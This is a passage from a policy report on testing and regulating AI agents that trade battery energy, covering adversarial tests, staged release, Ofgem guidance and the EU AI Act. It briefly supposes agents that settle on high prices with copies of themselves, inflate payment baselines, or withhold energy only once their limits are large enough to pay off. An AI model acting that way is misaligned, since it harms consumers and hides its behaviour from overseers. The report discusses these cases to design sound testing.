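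The simplest reactive simulation clears the market again with the agent's new bid and keeps the other bids fixed, as Eschenbaum did for Australian batteries. This would show the fall from $90 to $40 but not the price war. Simulating the price war requires rivals that respond, and the result then depends on how they are programmed. An agent might compete hard against sellers that bid at cost but settle on high prices with copies of itself. A useful test would include both kinds of rival, along with learning agents built by another team, and report the worst result as well as the average.

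In adversarial tests, people or programs look for conditions that break the claim. They might freeze a charge sensor at 90%, add a false price forecast of $300 and see whether the agent sells energy that the battery doesn't hold. Testing every combination of faults is impractical because twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, and each could occur at any of 288 intervals in a day. Testers therefore use software that keeps changing the conditions in whichever direction makes the failure worse.

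Testers need a different search to find payment loopholes. To detect baseline inflation, they have to simulate weeks of operation, with paid events at the end, and compare the household's ordinary consumption with what it would have been without the scheme. A single case disproves a claim that the agent never inflates the baseline. If the search finds none, the safety case should state what the testers tried and for how long, so that a reviewer can judge how strong that evidence is.

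In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and computes its bids on time, but nobody executes them. This exposes problems that don't appear in clean historical data, such as a forecast that arrives 40 seconds late. However, another program is still running the battery. Suppose the shadow agent decides to charge at noon, but the live program doesn't, and the battery is empty at 6 p.m. The shadow agent then offers nothing, so the evening sale goes untested. The tester can give the agent a virtual battery that follows its decisions, but this won't reproduce the real battery's faults.

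Only a staged release lets the agent act on the real grid. A limit that the agent cannot change caps its volume, and the aggregator raises the limit after each successful period. But small stages can make the agent look safer than it is. In the three-seller market, stages of 1, 2 and 4 MW would all leave the price at $90, and the agent would have a reason to hold energy back only at 6 MW. Similarly, if the first 100 homes are on 100 different feeders, the trial cannot test the effect of many homes sharing a cable. It would be better to put ten homes on one feeder early, with an engineer monitoring the cable.

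### A market full of approved agents

Suppose a second aggregator signs up ten other homes on the same feeder, each also limited to 4 kW. Its tests go as well as the first company's, but the two agents together can push 80 kW through a cable rated for 40 kW. Under the conditions above, adding these homes would also end the first aggregator's approval, so a company could shut down a competitor by recruiting its customers' neighbours. Neither company can solve this alone, so the network operator has to allocate the feeder's capacity. Each company can then cite its share in its safety case.

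Agents' failures also combine differently when they have a common cause. If 20 agents each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, at least one fails on 18% of days, but all 20 practically never fail together. If every failure comes from one shared forecast, all 20 fail on the same 1% of days, or three or four days a year. Each agent's record would be the same either way, so reviewing the 20 safety cases separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

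The market around an agent also changes as others adopt similar software. A simulation in which one learning agent faces 19 sellers that bid at cost can't support a claim about 20 learning agents. In its call for input, Ofgem asks that assurance cover "system-level behaviour" as well as model performance, including how risks spread between connected systems. A regulator or market operator would have to run much of the system-level testing, because no company has access to the other companies' agents.

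### When earlier evidence expires

Retraining changes the policy, so earlier tests of its behavior no longer apply. The new version might halve the average shortfall but still empty every battery before an unusually cold evening. The inverter tests and the cable rating remain valid, because the inverter's limit and the cable's capacity don't depend on the policy. A safety case that links each piece of evidence to a condition makes it fairly quick to identify which evidence still applies. Without those links, the company has to repeat every test or guess which results are still valid.

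An agent that keeps learning in the market is harder to approve because its behavior may change within days. One solution is to freeze the live policy, let a copy learn, and release the copy once a month after it passes a fixed set of tests. The agent adapts more slowly, but there are 12 versions a year to examine instead of the 365 that daily updates would produce. American reliability standards also discourage frequent updates. They require strict change management for systems with access to the computers used to operate the high-voltage grid, and Mondaq warns that companies may struggle to comply when they update AI models often.

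A change in market rules can invalidate evidence even if the software stays the same. For example, batteries bid differently after AEMO began publishing their charge levels, so a simulation built on the earlier bids would no longer have represented rivals' behavior accurately. If the baseline formula changed, the search for loopholes would have to be repeated, but the feeder tests would still be valid.

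Several organisations want continuous checks for this reason. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* recommends moving from one-off assessments to ongoing monitoring. That would catch gradual changes that an annual audit misses, such as a slow rise in undelivered energy. But monitoring finds a dangerous policy only once it is running, which is too late to save an overloaded transformer, so companies also need to assess agents before use.

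### What Britain has proposed and what is in force

Licence conditions and the ban on market manipulation already bind British energy companies, whatever software they use. Ofgem's guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, has a weaker status, as good practice that Ofgem encourages the sector to adopt. The May 2026 edition added a practice on explainability because companies increasingly use more advanced and agentic systems. When Ofgem consulted on a draft, Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, argued that ignoring the guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action.

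AI assurance in the energy sector is at an early stage. Ofgem's call for input, which ran from 17 June to 12 August 2026, introduced no requirements. It describes assurance from design through testing and deployment to monitoring and review, and lists stress tests, adversarial tests and third-party audits as possible methods. It reports that the sector has no shared understanding of what counts as sufficient evidence. Ofgem's consultation page, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, seeks views on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance, which would encourage companies to produce evidence but wouldn't oblige them to.

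The economics consultancy Oxera responded to the call for input with five recommendations:

- Ofgem should regulate only risks specific to energy that general rules don't already cover.
- It should clarify who is accountable when a company buys AI from a supplier.
- It should require continuous monitoring, and tests of outcomes on messy, real-world data.
- It should replace vague duties such as "algorithmic fairness" with numerical limits based on risk.
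- It should support shared test environments.

Numerical limits would make a safety case much easier to write and to reject. An outsider can check a claim such as "the agent delivers 95% of its sales on 29 days in 30". Limits on averages need care, because an agent can lower the average bill while cutting the exports of the same few homes every sunny day. Frontier Economics (2026), another consultancy that responded, treats wider benefit combined with harm to individuals as the difficult case.

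Companies can also discuss their plans in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, where a panel of experts examines a real or hypothetical use of AI against the guidance and existing rules. The July 2026 session dealt with investment in critical infrastructure. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants agreed that AI should support investment decisions but not make them, that nobody should base a major investment on a recommendation they can't explain or challenge, and that riskier uses need stronger checks. They also stressed data quality, existing governance processes and staff skills.

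These are participants' views, not Ofgem policy. They don't transfer directly to trading, where nobody approves each choice an agent makes. People can still approve the safety case and decide when to withdraw that approval.

Ofgem has also decided to pilot a technical sandbox in which selected participants test AI. Respondents raised data access and the use of synthetic data as issues, according to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox*. Both matter for trading agents, since a sandbox filled with fixed synthetic prices would miss the same problems as a back-test. The earlier call for input, Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2025), said that acceptance would be neither regulatory approval nor an endorsement, so a company shouldn't present its participation as either.

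Yu's independent review of AI in electricity networks makes recommendations in four areas: AI-enabled, risk-based planning and operation; consumer benefits from AI-driven flexibility; faster deployment of proven AI; and "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy". Faster deployment depends on governance, because the sector can't easily say which systems are proven until it has agreed what counts as sufficient evidence.

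The recommendations are not legally binding. The government intends to answer them in a broader strategy, according to *AI Champions adoption plans summaries*. In *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, McCluskey promised an AI in Energy Strategy for next year. The government opened a call for evidence on the day it published the review, so Britain is still gathering information for its policy on autonomous agents.

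### When the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk electricity systems don't apply yet. Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.

An agent that disconnects an overloaded line or cuts charging to protect a transformer could well qualify. A program that only chooses bids is less likely to, because if it sells too cheaply, its owner loses money but separate equipment still keeps power flows within limits. Manipulating a price doesn't by itself endanger health or property in the Act's sense, though it may be illegal and expensive for consumers.

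Many agents fall in between. An accompanying recital describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. The agent that schedules an aggregator's batteries is necessary for the scheme to function, which suggests that it isn't a safety component. But its failure could overload a cable, which suggests that it is one under the main definition. The provider's intended purpose also counts, so a company that sells the same program as a bidding tool and as protection for the local network may face different duties for each use. The operator of a small community scheme could also dispute that the scheme is critical infrastructure.

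Besides the logging duties described earlier, providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. For electricity systems, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside examiner, but has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and covered in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles approving an agent together with a range of permitted changes, and the value of the approval depends on how narrow that range is.

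The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Binding rules or guidance?

One argument for binding rules is that a company that skips testing doesn't bear the full cost of a failure. If three months of shadow operation costs an aggregator $200,000, a rival that skips it can offer households a better deal. If the rival's agent then burns out a transformer, the network operator and the neighbours bear much of the loss. Voluntary guidance shows careful companies how to test their agents but does little to stop others from skipping the tests. It also can't secure evidence that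 has to come from every company, such as which agents share a forecast or a feeder.

The case for guidance rather than detailed rules is that regulators don't yet know which tests to require. A rule written today might demand back-testing because it is cheap and familiar, and agents that withhold energy could pass. Detailed rules also favour large suppliers, which can spread the cost over many customers. Existing law also punishes many of the harmful outcomes. In its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, Ofgem considered the current framework adequate for AI but said this might change as use expands.

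The two approaches suit different parts of the problem. Even before the science of testing matures, a regulator can require companies to register their agents, stay within a share of each feeder's capacity, report failures and stop using an agent when its stated conditions no longer hold. techUK likewise wants the government and regulators to map where AI runs in critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it, and to use existing incident-reporting systems. Test methods could stay in guidance until there is better evidence of which ones predict failures.

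For AI trading, FERC similarly combines voluntary advice on testing with a binding ban on manipulation. Formal verification may eventually support stricter requirements for physical limits.

Any binding duty needs a threshold, and megawatts alone would be a poor one. A 1 MW limit would exempt ten homes that together export 50 kW, although that is enough to overload their feeder. The threshold for physical risks should depend on the agent's share of the feeder's capacity, and the threshold for price risks on the combined market share of all batteries that use the same program.
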